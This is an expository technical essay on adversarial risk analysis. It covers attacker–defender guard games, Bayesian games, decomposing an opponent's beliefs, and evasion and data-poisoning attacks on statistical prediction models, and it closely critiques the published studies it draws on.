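| Ignoring what the guard suggests | 2.7 | 0.2 × (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.36 |
| Using Bayes' rule | 2.7 | 0.2 × (0.69 × 30 + 0.31 × 1) ≈ 4.2 |

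The guard makes an attack on site 2 much less likely to succeed, but the attacker should still attack it, because he can infer from the guard's presence that success there is probably worth a great deal.

A defender can exploit this. Suppose site 2 holds no store. If she guards site 1, he attacks site 2 and she loses 0.9 on average. If she guards site 2, he believes she has something to protect and attacks there, and she loses only 0.2. So she would like to bluff. But if she always guarded site 2, whether or not it held a store, he could infer nothing from the guard. He would go back to attacking site 1, and she would lose 2.7.

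This is a signalling game, which game theorists solve by finding an equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. Here she always guards site 2 if it holds a store, and bluffs by guarding it with probability 0.33 if it doesn't. If he sees a guard there, the probability of a store is 0.43, and both attacks are worth 2.7 to him. He then attacks the guarded site with probability 0.72, which makes her indifferent about bluffing. He can take the probabilities $p_A(d \mid v)$ that he needs for Bayes' rule from this equilibrium, but only if his prior probability of a store and both players' payoffs are common knowledge.

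An attacker who forecasts instead must estimate those probabilities himself, though they don't have to be exact. If he keeps the 0.9 for a real store, he should attack the guarded site whenever he thinks she bluffs less than about 30 per cent of the time. To judge how often she bluffs, he has to consider how she expects him to interpret her guard. So even though he can see what she did, he still has to consider her beliefs about him, because one fact is hidden from him.

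Rios and Rios Insua work through a larger example from the defender's side. She has secretly divided her resources equally between two sites. She can openly move some from one site to the other, and then the attacker chooses which site to attack. The attacked site's chance of surviving equals its share of the resources. If he knew the original division, she should leave the sites equal, and he would have no reason to prefer either.

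But the defender believes that the attacker overrates site 1's original defences. She thinks his average estimate of its share of her resources is between 50 and 80 per cent, so she expects him to attack site 2. According to the analysis, she should move 15 per cent of her resources from site 1 to site 2. She then gives probability 0.94 to an attack on site 2, so the attacked site survives with probability 0.94 × 0.65 + 0.06 × 0.35, or about 0.63, compared with 0.5 if she moved nothing. She shouldn't move much more than 15 per cent, because he would conclude that site 1 had become the weaker one.

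Moving 15 per cent the other way, to site 1, is also slightly better than doing nothing, with a survival probability of about 0.53. When he sees her reinforce site 1, he lowers his estimate of its original strength, and she puts the probability of an attack there at 0.59. Both gains depend on her being right about what he believes.

### When the defence is a statistical model

The same distinctions apply when the defence is software, such as a spam filter or a program that estimates house prices. The defender's choice *d* is then her choice of model, data and settings. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues match the three arrangements to terms from computer security in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). In a black-box attack, the attacker has no information about the system, which corresponds to simultaneous play. In a white-box attack, he knows the system fully, so he has in effect seen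 the defence. In a grey-box attack, he knows only part of the system.

Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Disruption of Conditional Inference on Multivariate Gaussians*, compare an attacker who knows a model fully with one who knows it only partly. The model is a multivariate Gaussian, which extends the bell curve to several quantities that vary together. A decision-maker observes some of these quantities and uses them to estimate the rest. The attacker can alter the observed values, *z*, within limits. He wants to distort the estimates as much as possible while keeping the altered values plausible enough that nobody notices.

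Let $\phi_1(z)$ measure the distortion and $\phi_2(z)$ the plausibility, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ for how much he cares about each. With full knowledge, he solves

$$\max_z \; w_1\phi_1(z) + w_2\phi_2(z)$$

For Gaussian models, both distortion and plausibility are quadratic in the altered values. The problem can still be hard, because as the attacker moves the values further, distortion grows and plausibility falls, both at an increasing rate. When plausibility dominates, the objective has a single peak that standard methods find easily. Otherwise it may have many local peaks.

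With partial knowledge, he has a prior distribution over the model's unknown parameters and maximises the average:

$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}\big[w_1\phi_1(z) + w_2\phi_2(z)\big]$$

This is the formula for choosing against a forecast, with possible models in place of possible guard positions.

Even an attacker whose beliefs are right on average may choose a different attack from one who knows the model. This is because the objective depends on the inverse of the variances, and beliefs that average to the correct variance can still average to the wrong inverse. If a variance is 1 and the attacker thinks it equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, his average for the variance is correct, but his average for its inverse is (2 + 0.67) / 2, or about 1.33, instead of 1.

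Caballero and colleagues tried this on three problems, with priors centred on the true model. In the first, the decision-maker used an index of house values in eleven Arizona counties to estimate values in four others. The attacker could change each figure by up to $15,000, and did about as well with partial knowledge as with full knowledge. On a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the fully informed attacker moved the decision-maker's conclusions by 255 and the partly informed one by 257, while random changes moved them by 109. Both attackers pushed the estimate for one county from $45,000 to $75,000.

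In the second problem, a lender estimated the interest rate on a loan from seven facts about the borrower. The attacker's knowledge mattered more here. The true data gave a rate of 12.7 per cent, which the fully informed attacker lowered to 12.1 per cent and the partly informed one only to 12.5. In the third problem, the decision-maker tracked a moving object from noisy measurements of its position. The fully informed attacker sometimes disguised the object's path and sometimes its speed, depending on the weights and limits. The partly informed attacker showed no such trade-off and made the object appear further north and less far east in every setting.

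Concealing a model's parameters seems to protect the defender when it leaves the attacker with wrong beliefs, and to do little when he can guess the model roughly. Caballero and colleagues suggest that concealment may be a defence in its own right because uncertainty complicates the search for the best attack. Their results point more to the quality of the attacker's beliefs. The search took the partly informed attacker ten or twenty seconds instead of less than one, which is too small a delay to deter many attackers. But when they replaced the prior in the house-price problem with four others, the distortion ranged from 38 to 310, and with two of the four it was smaller than random changes achieved. The largest distortion isn't necessarily the best attack, since the attacker also cares about plausibility.

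Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, extend the idea to an attacker who doesn't know what kind of model he faces. He lists candidate models $M_1, \dots, M_K$ and gives each a prior probability $\pi_i$. His prediction of the system's output *y* for an altered input *x′* is then the weighted average

$$p(y \mid x') = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \pi_i\, p(y \mid x', M_i)$$

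The attacker chooses *x′* as if this average were the defender's model. If he can see some of the real model's outputs, he can also revise the weights.

Caballero and colleagues average the attacker's objective over the candidate models, which isn't always the same as averaging the models' predictions. Suppose that the attacker wants the system to output 3, and that two candidate models are equally likely. If he chooses an input for which one model outputs 1 and the other 5, the average prediction is 3, but he will miss by 2 whichever model is right. An input for which both models output 2.5 would be better, because he would miss by only 0.5. The two methods agree if he wants the output to be as high as possible, because only the average output then matters to him.

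Arce and colleagues tested how much missing knowledge weakens an attack, but not how much of that loss the averaging recovers. In one experiment, the attacker is a winery that alters its reported measurements so that a neural network will value the wine at a target of 3. Not knowing the network's architecture barely weakened the attack. At the largest alteration allowed, the winery's typical error was 0.43 if it knew only the seven most informative of the eleven measurements, 0.73 if it had only a third of the training data, and 1.36 if it knew only the seven least informative measurements. In a simpler regression problem, an attacker with different data and a different prior tried to make the model less certain of its predictions, and failed however large the alterations were. Arce and colleagues consider keeping such information from attackers a possible defence, but only a partial one.

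Other work assumes full knowledge. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, study an attacker who deletes or duplicates some of the data before the defender analyses them. He knows the data, the defender's prior and her statistical model. If he wants to change a decision, he also knows her utilities, which he needs because he moves before she decides and has to predict her response. An attacker who sees a finished defence does not need them. With full knowledge, he can predict her response with certainty. In one example, deleting 7 of the 919 homes in a radon survey reversed the recommendation to treat a new home for radon, although all seven were in other counties. Naveiro and colleagues describe their aim as defensive and treat the fully informed attacker as a benchmark. An attacker who had to forecast the defender's model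 or utilities would probably do worse.

### Bayesian games

To handle what players don't know about each other, game theory uses Harsanyi's 1967 proposal to describe each player's private information as a type. A player's type, written τ, fixes their utilities and probabilities. Each player knows their own type but not the other's. In a Bayesian game, the types come from a distribution $\pi(\tau_D, \tau_A)$, the common prior, which is common knowledge. Each player conditions it on their own type to get probabilities for the other's.

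A strategy in such a game assigns an action to each of a player's types. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which every type of each player chooses an action that maximizes its average payoff over the other player's types, given that player's strategy.

Rios and Rios Insua consider the assumption of a common prior unrealistic in counterterrorism because it implies that the players must disclose their true beliefs about each other. This is slightly overstated, since a theorist can assume a common prior without supposing that anyone disclosed it. But an analyst advising the defender still has to justify assuming that the attacker shares her beliefs about how types are distributed, and it is hard to see what evidence she would have.

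This assumption turns out not to matter when the defender moves first and the attacker sees what she did. Banks and colleagues prove that the Bayesian game and the forecast then recommend the same defence. Let $a^*(d,\tau)$ be the best response of an attacker of type τ to defence *d*. In the Bayesian game, she chooses *d* to maximise

$$\int u_D\big(d,\,a^*(d,\tau)\big)\,\pi(\tau)\,\mathrm{d}\tau$$

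which averages her utility over his types. For any given type, her utility is $u_D(d,a)$ for the one attack *a* that this type chooses. We can write that as a sum over all attacks, using an indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ that equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Changing the order of the sum and the integral then gives

$$\int \Big[\sum_a u_D(d,a)\,\mathbf{1}[a^*(d,\tau)=a]\Big]\pi(\tau)\,\mathrm{d}\tau \;=\; \sum_a u_D(d,a)\Big[\int \mathbf{1}[a^*(d,\tau)=a]\,\pi(\tau)\,\mathrm{d}\tau\Big]$$

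The last bracket is the total probability of the types that respond to *d* with attack *a*, which is $p_D(a \mid d)$. The right-hand side is therefore the expected utility she would calculate from her forecast. Banks and colleagues also allow a continuous range of attacks. The sum then becomes a second integral, and the step changes the order of integration.

We can check the algebra on the example of the defender with imperfect guards. The attacker's possible values for site 1 were 2, 3 and 9, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and we can treat these as three types. If the defender guards site 1, the first two types attack site 2, at an average loss to her of 0.9, and the third attacks site 1, at an average loss of 0.6. Averaging over types gives 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. In the forecast, we group the first two types because both attack site 2, which gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3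 × 0.6 = 0.81.

The result requires her to use the same distribution over his values and beliefs in both calculations, and to assume in both that he maximises expected utility. He doesn't need to know that distribution. He has already seen her defence, so his best response doesn't depend on what he thinks of her or what he thinks she thinks of him. The argument doesn't apply directly to the secret store, where his response to the guard depends on how often he thinks she bluffs.

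In simultaneous play, an attacker type's best response depends on its forecast of the defender's choice as well as on its own values. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium requires that forecast to match what she does, but the forecast approach does not.

Suppose the three attacker types are the same, the guards are perfect, and the attacker can't see which site is guarded before choosing. The type that values site 1 at 9 attacks it if he thinks the probability of a guard there is below 0.9. For the other two types, the thresholds are 0.75 and about 0.67. The defender is indifferent between the sites when the overall probability of an attack on site 1 is 1/4. In the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, she guards site 1 with probability 0.9, the type that values it most attacks it with probability 5/6, and the other two always attack site 2. The overall probability of an attack on site 1 is then 0.3 × 5/6 = 1/4, as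 required.

Now suppose that she has the same beliefs about his values but forms her own view of what he expects:

- If she thinks he expects a guard at site 1 with probability 0.8, only the highest type attacks it. She gives that attack a probability of 0.3 and guards site 1 for certain.
- If she thinks he expects a guard there with probability 0.95, no type attacks it. She guards site 2 for certain.

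In equilibrium, the defender guards site 2 only one time in ten. The attacker's values are the same in all these cases, which differ only in what she thinks he believes about her. She cannot hold either view if the two players have a common prior and the equilibrium condition holds.

Sealed-bid auctions have the same structure, since no bidder sees another's bid. According to *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019), the forecast approach differs from a Bayesian game mainly in that it lets bidders have different beliefs that aren't commonly known, and looks for a good bid for one of them instead of an equilibrium for all. The two approaches can still give the same bid, as in Banks and colleagues' example of a bidder who assumes that her only rival is solving for the Bayes-Nash equilibrium. She works out the distribution of his bids from that assumption, and her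 best bid against it is her equilibrium bid. With three bidders the approaches can disagree, because she may expect one rival to bid high while believing that the other expects that rival to bid low.

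## Deriving the opponent's choice from uncertain values and beliefs

In the earlier examples, the attacker believed that the defender guards site 1 with probability 0.6. He could justify a number like this better by deriving it from answers to easier questions, such as how much she would mind losing each site and where she expects him to strike. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) proposed a method for doing this, also called adversarial risk analysis.

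The attacker writes down the defender's decision problem as if he were advising her. He doesn't know her values and beliefs, so he draws them many times from distributions that describe what he thinks they might be, and finds her best choice for each draw. He uses the share of draws in which her best choice is to guard site 1 as his probability that she will guard it.

### The procedure

A defender who maximises expected utility uses the same formula as the attacker, with her own utilities and beliefs in place of his. To solve it for her, he would need her utilities $u_D$, her probabilities $p_D$ for the results of each pair of acts, and her forecast $\pi_D$ of his attack. He knows none of them exactly, so he puts a distribution on each. Capital letters mark the uncertain versions:

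$$D^* = \arg\max_{d} \sum_{a} \Big[\sum_{s} U_D(d,s)\,P_D(s \mid d,a)\Big]\,\Pi_D(a), \qquad \pi_A(d) = \Pr(D^* = d)$$

These uncertain inputs are usually called random utilities and probabilities. The defender doesn't choose at random. She knows her own values and beliefs, which are random only from her opponent's point of view.

Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, set out the calculation step by step for an organisation that fears an attack by one of its own employees. With the roles reversed, the attacker's version is:

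1. Draw one set of utilities, one set of outcome probabilities and one forecast of the attack from their distributions.
2. Calculate the expected utility of each of the defender's acts, using the inputs just drawn.
3. Record the act with the highest expected utility.
4. Repeat this *N* times. The forecast probability of each act is the fraction of draws in which it came out best.

He then uses these probabilities in the formula for his own choice. Step 3 assumes that she maximises expected utility, but he can use another rule there if he thinks she decides differently.

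If she could see his move before making hers, he would not need to know her forecast of it, but he would have to run the procedure once for each of his options. This is the careful way to build the conditional forecasts that a player who moves first needs.

An act that is not best in any draw gets a probability of zero. Banks and colleagues show that a player can sometimes identify such acts before drawing anything. Suppose the defender could also abandon both sites at a loss of 6, and the attacker is sure that she would lose at most 5 if either site fell. Whatever he does, abandoning both is worse for her than guarding one of them. He can rule out that option, check whether any of his own attacks are now dominated, and repeat until he can rule out no more options.

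### The two-site game with uncertain inputs

Suppose that the defender's loss is still 1 if she loses site 2, and is *v* if she loses site 1. The attacker used to know that *v* was 3. Now he thinks only that it lies between 1 and 5, with all values equally likely, written *v* ~ U(1, 5). Let *r* be the probability she assigns to an attack on site 1. He has not yet thought about what she believes about him, so he uses *r* ~ U(0, 1).

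If she guards site 1, she expects to lose 1 − *r*. If she guards site 2, she expects to lose *vr*. She therefore guards site 1 when *r* is greater than 1/(1 + *v*). Four draws might look like this:

| *v* | *r* | 1/(1 + *v*) | She guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | site 1 |
| 4.0 | 0.12 | 0.20 | site 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.40 | site 2 |
| 3.0 | 0.80 | 0.25 | site 1 |

The attacker would need many more draws than this, but the game is simple enough to solve exactly. Because *r* is uniform, the probability that it exceeds 1/(1 + *v*) is 1 − 1/(1 + *v*) for any given *v*. Averaging over *v* gives

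$$\pi_A(\text{guards site 1}) = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\int_1^5 \frac{\mathrm{d}v}{1+v} = 1 - \frac{\ln 3}{4} \approx 0.725$$

This is just below the threshold of 0.75. Attacking site 1 is worth 3 × 0.275 ≈ 0.82 to him and attacking site 2 is worth 0.73, so he attacks site 1.

Now suppose he thinks she values site 1 slightly more, with *v* ~ U(2, 6). The same calculation gives 1 − ln(7/3)/4, or about 0.788. Attacking site 1 is now worth 0.64 and attacking site 2 is worth 0.79, so he attacks site 2. Shifting the range up by 1 has reversed his decision, even though the old and new ranges mostly overlap.

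Other changes to the inputs have larger effects:

| What he thinks about *v* and *r* | Probability that she guards site 1 | Best attack |
|---|---|---|
| *v* ~ U(1, 5), *r* ~ U(0, 1) | 0.725 | site 1 |
| *v* ~ U(2, 6), *r* ~ U(0, 1) | 0.788 | site 2 |
| *v* ~ U(1, 5), *r* ~ U(0, 0.5) | 0.451 | site 1 |
| *v* ~ U(1, 5), *r* ~ U(0.5, 1) | 1 | site 2 |
| *v* ~ U(1, 5), *r* = (*v* − 1)/4 | 0.691 | site 1 |
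| *v* ~ U(1, 5), *r* = (5 − *v*)/4 | 0.809 | site 2 |

The defender's belief about the attacker matters much more here than her value for site 1. If he learned only that she thinks an attack on site 1 is more likely than not, he could be certain that she guards it. In the last two cases, *v* and *r* have the same ranges as in the first case, but *r* depends on *v*. A defender who values site 1 highly might expect the attacker to want it too, so *r* would rise with *v*. The attacker shouldn't treat *v* and *r* as independent just because that makes them easier to draw.

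He can't replace the distributions with their averages either. If *v* were 3 and *r* were 0.5, she would certainly guard site 1, and he would attack site 2. The full calculation with *v* ~ U(1, 5) includes the cases in which she leaves site 1 open, so he should attack site 1 instead.

The forecast is therefore only as reliable as its inputs, and a figure like 0.725 can look more exact than it is. The attacker should vary each input over the range he finds credible and see whether his best attack changes. If it stays the same, he needn't refine that input; otherwise, he should check how much he could lose by choosing the wrong attack. He loses 0.15 on average if he attacks site 1 when the true probability is 0.788. But if the defender thinks an attack there is more likely than not, attacking it gains him nothing, so he would do well to focus on refining *r*.

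The number of draws matters too when a forecast is close to a threshold. If he estimated the 0.725 from 1,000 draws, the standard error would be 0.014, and he would have about a 4 per cent chance of getting an estimate above 0.75 and choosing the wrong site. With 10,000 draws this chance is negligible. Rios and Rios Insua use only 1,000 draws in one example, but there the defender's two options have estimated expected utilities of 77 and 15, so a small error in the forecast is unlikely to change the choice.

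### Probabilities proportional to expected utility

An earlier method also starts from the opponent's decision problem but ends differently. Paté-Cornell and Guikema (2002), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats*, wanted to help the United States decide which attacks to prepare for. Analysts estimate what each kind of attack would be worth to a terrorist group and how likely the group thinks it is to succeed. They then make the probability of each attack proportional to its expected utility for the group:

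$$\pi_D(a) = \frac{\psi_A(a)}{\sum_{x}\psi_A(x)}$$

Here $\psi_A(a)$ is the analysts' single estimate of the expected utility of attack *a*. In Paté-Cornell and Guikema's illustration, which uses fictitious numbers, one group's expected utility is 12.2 for repeated conventional attacks on cities, 8.3 for smallpox, 5.6 for a dirty bomb and 0.27 for a nuclear warhead. They turn these into probabilities of 0.47, 0.31, 0.21 and 0.01.

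But a group that maximises expected utility would choose conventional attacks every time. Paté-Cornell and Guikema accept that this would follow if the analysts knew the group's utilities for certain, and they say their rule partly reflects the analysts' uncertainty. However, the formula doesn't measure that uncertainty, so the same utilities would give the same probabilities whether the analysts had guessed them or read them in the group's own papers.

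The two-site game shows how the proportional rule can mislead the attacker. Suppose he has learned that *v* is 3 and *r* is 0.5. The defender will certainly guard site 1, since this gives her an expected loss of 0.5 instead of 1.5. If the attacker measures her utility by the value that survives out of a total of 4, as Williams does, her expected utilities are 3.5 and 2.5. Under the proportional rule, he gives a guard at site 1 a probability of only 3.5/6, or 0.58, so he attacks site 1 even though she is certain to guard it.

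The rule also depends on the zero point of the utility scale, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every utility in the terrorism example would leave the group's preferences unchanged but raise the probability of a nuclear warhead from about 1 to about 15 per cent.

So the proportional rule is hard to justify as a forecast of what someone who maximises expected utility will choose. It may still reasonably describe people who usually choose the better option.

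### Choosing the distributions

According to Rios and Rios Insua, the inputs can come from records of the opponent's past decisions, from experts, or, when no other information is available, from a non-informative distribution such as the uniform one for *r*. *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, by Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues, describes several ways to turn what experts say into the distributions an analyst needs. Its simplest example shows that this may take only a few judgements.

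In the example, a defender chooses whether to install a defence. The attacker sees her choice, then attacks or stays away. He likes a successful attack best and a failed one least, so we can set his utilities for these to 1 and 0. Staying away has some utility *u* in between. By the definition of utility, he would be indifferent between attacking and staying away if his chance of success were *u*, so he attacks if he thinks his chance is higher than *u*.

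The defender thinks *u* lies between 0 and 1 and follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 2, which has a mean of 1/3 and makes low values the most likely. She thinks the attacker's own estimate of his chance of success is between 0.5 and 1 if she installs nothing, and between 0.1 and 0.4 if she installs the defence, with all values in each range equally likely.

For a given chance of success *x*, the probability that *u* is below *x* is 1 − (1 − *x*)². Averaging this over the two ranges gives an attack probability of about 0.92 without the defence and 0.43 with it. Ríos Insua and colleagues get the same figures from a million draws. The defence makes an attack less than half as likely, and she should count this among its benefits, along with any attacks it stops.

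An expert is unlikely to name the parameters of a beta distribution, but may be able to give a best guess *m* and say how far off it might be. If the analyst turns this into a variance *ν*, the parameters are

$$\alpha = m\left(\frac{m(1-m)}{\nu} - 1\right), \qquad \beta = (1-m)\left(\frac{m(1-m)}{\nu} - 1\right)$$

Suppose the attacker's best guess for *r* is 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2 (variance 0.04). The formulas give α = 2 and β = 3. If he uses this distribution instead of the uniform one and keeps *v* ~ U(1, 5), his probability that she guards site 1 falls from 0.725 to 0.69.

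With three or more possible events, the probabilities must also add up to 1. The Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to several quantities, ensures this. Suppose there are three sites, and the attacker's best guesses for the defender's probabilities of an attack on each are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. He needs only one more judgement, such as a variance of 0.025 for the first probability. The parameters then add up to 0.5 × 0.5/0.025 − 1 = 9, and dividing this total in proportion to the guesses gives 4.5, 2.7 and 1.8. This method is convenient but rather rigid, because that one judgement also fixes how sure he is about the other two probabilities.

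Ríos Insua and colleagues suggest that a player can use their own probability as the best guess if the opponent seems to have similar information. This shortcut may be dangerous. Brown and Cox (2011) point out in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that terrorists can research their options before choosing, so they may act on probabilities that differ from the analysts'.

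Utilities usually take more work, because an opponent may want several things at once. An analyst can score each outcome on each objective, weight the scores and add them up. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so a Dirichlet distribution can describe the uncertainty about them too. Ríos Insua and colleagues also describe a method from Wang and Bier in which experts only rank the opponent's options. The method finds a distribution of weights that would reproduce the rankings, and it allows for an objective that the experts have not thought of.

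The opponent's attitude to risk is also unknown. Analysts often model it with an exponential utility, such as 1 − e^(−λ*V*) for an outcome of value *V*, where a larger λ means a stronger dislike of risk. They then put a distribution on λ too. Suppose that *v* = 3 in the two-site game measures physical damage rather than utility, and that the defender's disutility from damage *x* is e^(λ*x*) − 1. With λ = 0.5, losing site 1 is more than five times as bad for her as losing site 2, instead of three times. She then guards site 1 if *r* is above 0.16 instead of 0.25, so an attacker who overlooked her dislike of risk would underestimate the chance that site 1 is guarded.

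Ríos Insua and colleagues apply all of this to a larger example. A computer user can connect to a site by a safe route, which costs €150,000, or by a risky route, with or without a €50,000 security key. If she takes the risky route, a criminal may attack. She is unsure what an attack would cost him, how much he would gain, how much damage he expects to do and how much he likes risk. They estimate from a million draws that he attacks with probability 0.66 if she has no key and 0.23 if she has one. They recommend the risky route with the key.

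The example also shows how easy it is to get a distribution wrong. The fraction of assets that a user without the key loses in an attack is meant to have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15, which requires beta parameters of about 5.8 and 3.9. The example instead uses 0.36 and 0.24, which would be correct if 0.15 were the *variance*. With these parameters, the user tends to lose either nearly everything or nearly nothing, which is much worse for someone who dislikes risk. The same error affects attacks on a user with a key. Correcting both errors while keeping the attack probabilities unchanged doesn't change the recommendation, but it moves the risky route without a key from last place to second.

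### Does decomposition beat direct judgement?

This takes much more effort than asking an expert how likely an attack is. The effort is worthwhile if people judge the parts of the problem better than the whole. Paté-Cornell and Guikema found that some of the experts they interviewed ranked threats differently from their model, and that specialists in biological weapons tended to focus on biological attacks. They attribute most of the differences to people recalling recent or familiar cases too easily. Their explanation is plausible, but the disagreement doesn't show whether the model or the experts were right.

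Ríos Insua and colleagues argue that decomposition gives more precise forecasts, and support this with a simulation. They return to the attacker who either attacks or stays away. For direct judgement, they assume that an expert knows only that a defence doesn't make an attack more likely. The attack probabilities with and without the defence are then uniformly distributed over all pairs that meet this condition, and each has a variance of 1/18, or about 0.056.

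For the decomposition, they let *u* be uniform between 0 and 1 and give the attacker's two chances of success the same distribution as the pairs above. They run the procedure 10,000 times, with 10,000 draws in each run, and report a variance of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ for each attack probability. They conclude that direct judgement could match this precision only if the expert already knew that both probabilities lay within about 0.01 of one half.

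But the two variances measure different things. Because *u* is uniform, the exact probability of an attack equals the attacker's average chance of success, which is 2/3 without the defence and 1/3 with it. Every run estimates these same two numbers. When an event has probability *p*, its frequency in *N* draws has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, so for both 2/3 and 1/3 we get

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N} = \frac{2/9}{10^4} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{-5}$$

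This is the reported variance, so it measures only simulation error. Using a million draws per run would make it a hundred times smaller without adding any information about the attacker. The 1/18 describes how widely direct judgements might differ. A fair comparison would require knowing how widely the decomposed forecasts differ when different experts supply the inputs, but the simulation keeps the inputs fixed.

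The other variances that Ríos Insua and colleagues report fit this explanation. With more informative inputs, one variance falls to 1.42 × 10⁻⁵ and the other rises to 2.35 × 10⁻⁵. The exact attack probabilities for those inputs are about 0.83 and 0.38. The value of *p*(1 − *p*) is smaller for 0.83 than for 2/3 but larger for 0.38 than for 1/3.

Even a like-for-like comparison of variances would not show which forecasts are more accurate. For example, an expert who always answers 0.5 is perfectly consistent but gives little help in predicting the opponent's choice. A fair test would have the same people forecast the same real decisions both directly and through the decomposition, then score both sets of forecasts against the choices actually made.

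*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this kind run in April 2019. First, 96 members of the public gave a direct probability for each of three possible events in the next 30 days: Theresa May calling elections, the head of Coca-Cola announcing a cannabis drink, and Rafael Nadal entering a hard-court tournament. For each event, they then estimated the lowest chance of success at which the person would act, *u*, and the actual chance of success, *c*. Participants earned more money for more accurate direct forecasts.

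Gomez and colleagues turned *u* and *c* into forecasts in four ways. The first predicts with certainty that the person acts if *c* is above *u*. The second is adversarial risk analysis, which adds uncertainty to both estimates, and adds more for participants who said they knew little about the subject. The third is a proportional rule like Paté-Cornell and Guikema's, *c*/(*c* + *u*). The fourth is the logit rule, eᶜ/(eᶜ + eᵘ), which comes from economists' models of choice.

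They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. The first method did worse than direct judgement because each of its mistakes got the worst possible score, 1. The other three did better than direct judgement, and none of them was clearly the best. The proportional rule therefore did about as well as adversarial risk analysis, despite its weaker foundation. But for all four methods, about half of the scores were worse than 0.25.

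It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from thinking about the opponent's problem. Since *u* and *c* lie between 0 and 1, the logit rule can only give forecasts between 0.27 and 0.73, which limits how wrong they can be. Moving the direct forecasts towards 0.5 might have helped just as much. Gomez and colleagues found that the decomposition tended to help the worst forecasters and harm the best, as one would expect from such an adjustment.

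The 288 forecasts also covered only three events, so they are much weaker evidence than forecasts of 288 separate events would be. None of the events seems to have happened, in which case a participant who answered zero every time would have had a perfect score. More encouragingly, the participants who revised their direct forecasts after thinking about *u* and *c* improved their scores by 0.05 on average, although most participants made no revisions.

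Earlier research suggests that deriving an opponent's choice from their values and beliefs could be either more or less accurate than judging it directly. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* found that experts using unaided judgement did little better than novices at forecasting decisions in eight real conflicts, and neither group did much better than guessing, so direct judgement should not be hard to improve on. But *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), which tested 280 people on ten problems, found that decomposition helped people estimate extreme and uncertain quantities but often made their other estimates less accurate.

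A better test would use many decisions, including examples of both outcomes, and forecasters who know the field. It would also compare the decomposition with direct forecasts moved towards 0.5 by the same amount. Simulated contests can't replace such a test. In *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026), a simulated traveller choosing a route against an opponent does better with adversarial risk analysis. This shows how much a good model of an opponent can help, but not whether people can build one for a real opponent.

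### Computing cost

The procedure solves the opponent's problem once for every draw. If the opponent sees the supported player's move first, it must do this for each possible move. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, shows how fast the computation grows in a game where two commanders divide their forces among *n* targets in steps of a tenth. The second commander sees the first's allocation before choosing, and the first doesn't know how much the second values each target.

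With two targets, each commander has 11 ways to divide the forces, and with five targets each has 1,001. The first commander has to consider every pair of divisions. For n targets, El-Amine also assumes 10ⁿ draws of the opponent's values and divides the range of possible results at each target into ten intervals, which gives 10ⁿ combinations of results. Multiplying the numbers of pairs, draws and combinations gives roughly the number of calculations, which rises from about a million with two targets to about 10 quadrillion with five.

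Much of this effort goes into options that are clearly bad. El-Amine reduces this waste with optimal computational budget allocation. The program first tries every option a few times, then gives more of the further draws to options whose results vary widely or whose averages are close to the best so far. If two options vary equally and one is half as far from the best average as the other, the closer one gets four times as many draws. The program uses the same technique within each draw to find the opponent's best reply.

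With five targets, this took 44 hours instead of 43 days and found the same best option. If anything, the comparison favours the older approach, because El-Amine had chosen utilities that allowed exact formulas for part of the work. Without those formulas, an exhaustive search took 26 minutes for two targets and was infeasible for three or more. With three targets, though, the new method was slower than the search that used the formulas, taking 24 minutes instead of 9.

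Banks and colleagues also recommend augmented simulation, which combines sampling and optimisation. The program treats the supported player's own choice as one more random quantity and samples it together with the opponent's act. It picks each pair of acts with a probability proportional to the player's utility for that pair times the forecast probability of the opponent's act. Each of the player's options then turns up in proportion to its expected utility, so the most frequent one is the best.

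This works well when one option is clearly better than the rest, and less well when two are close. With a forecast of 0.725 in the two-site game, site 1 would appear in about 53 per cent of the samples and site 2 in 47 per cent, so the attacker would need a fairly large number of samples to tell which site appeared more often.

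## Beliefs about beliefs, and where to stop

The attacker's forecast in the two-site game depended most on *r*, the defender's probability that he attacks site 1. He let *r* be anything between 0 and 1 because he had not thought about what she believes about him. When he does think about it, he runs into an objection from Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook, which Wang (2011), in *Two Applications of Adversarial Risk Analysis*, quotes and tries to answer. Applied to the two-site game, it goes like this:

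1. To forecast where the defender puts her guard, the attacker imagines himself in her position.
2. He sees that her best choice depends on where she expects him to strike.
3. If she is intelligent, she works that out by imagining herself in his position, where the best attack depends on his forecast of her.
4. So he can't predict her until he knows what an intelligent person would expect of him, which is the question he began with.
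5. He must therefore give up on forecasting and try to "solve all players' decision problems simultaneously", which means looking for an equilibrium.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the third is a claim about how the defender thinks, and it may be false. She may expect him at site 1 because the last three attackers went there, or because her superior says so. If he has such evidence about *r*, he can use it and avoid the circular reasoning. Kadane and Larkey would presumably answer this way, since *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* treats the other players' beliefs as an empirical matter.

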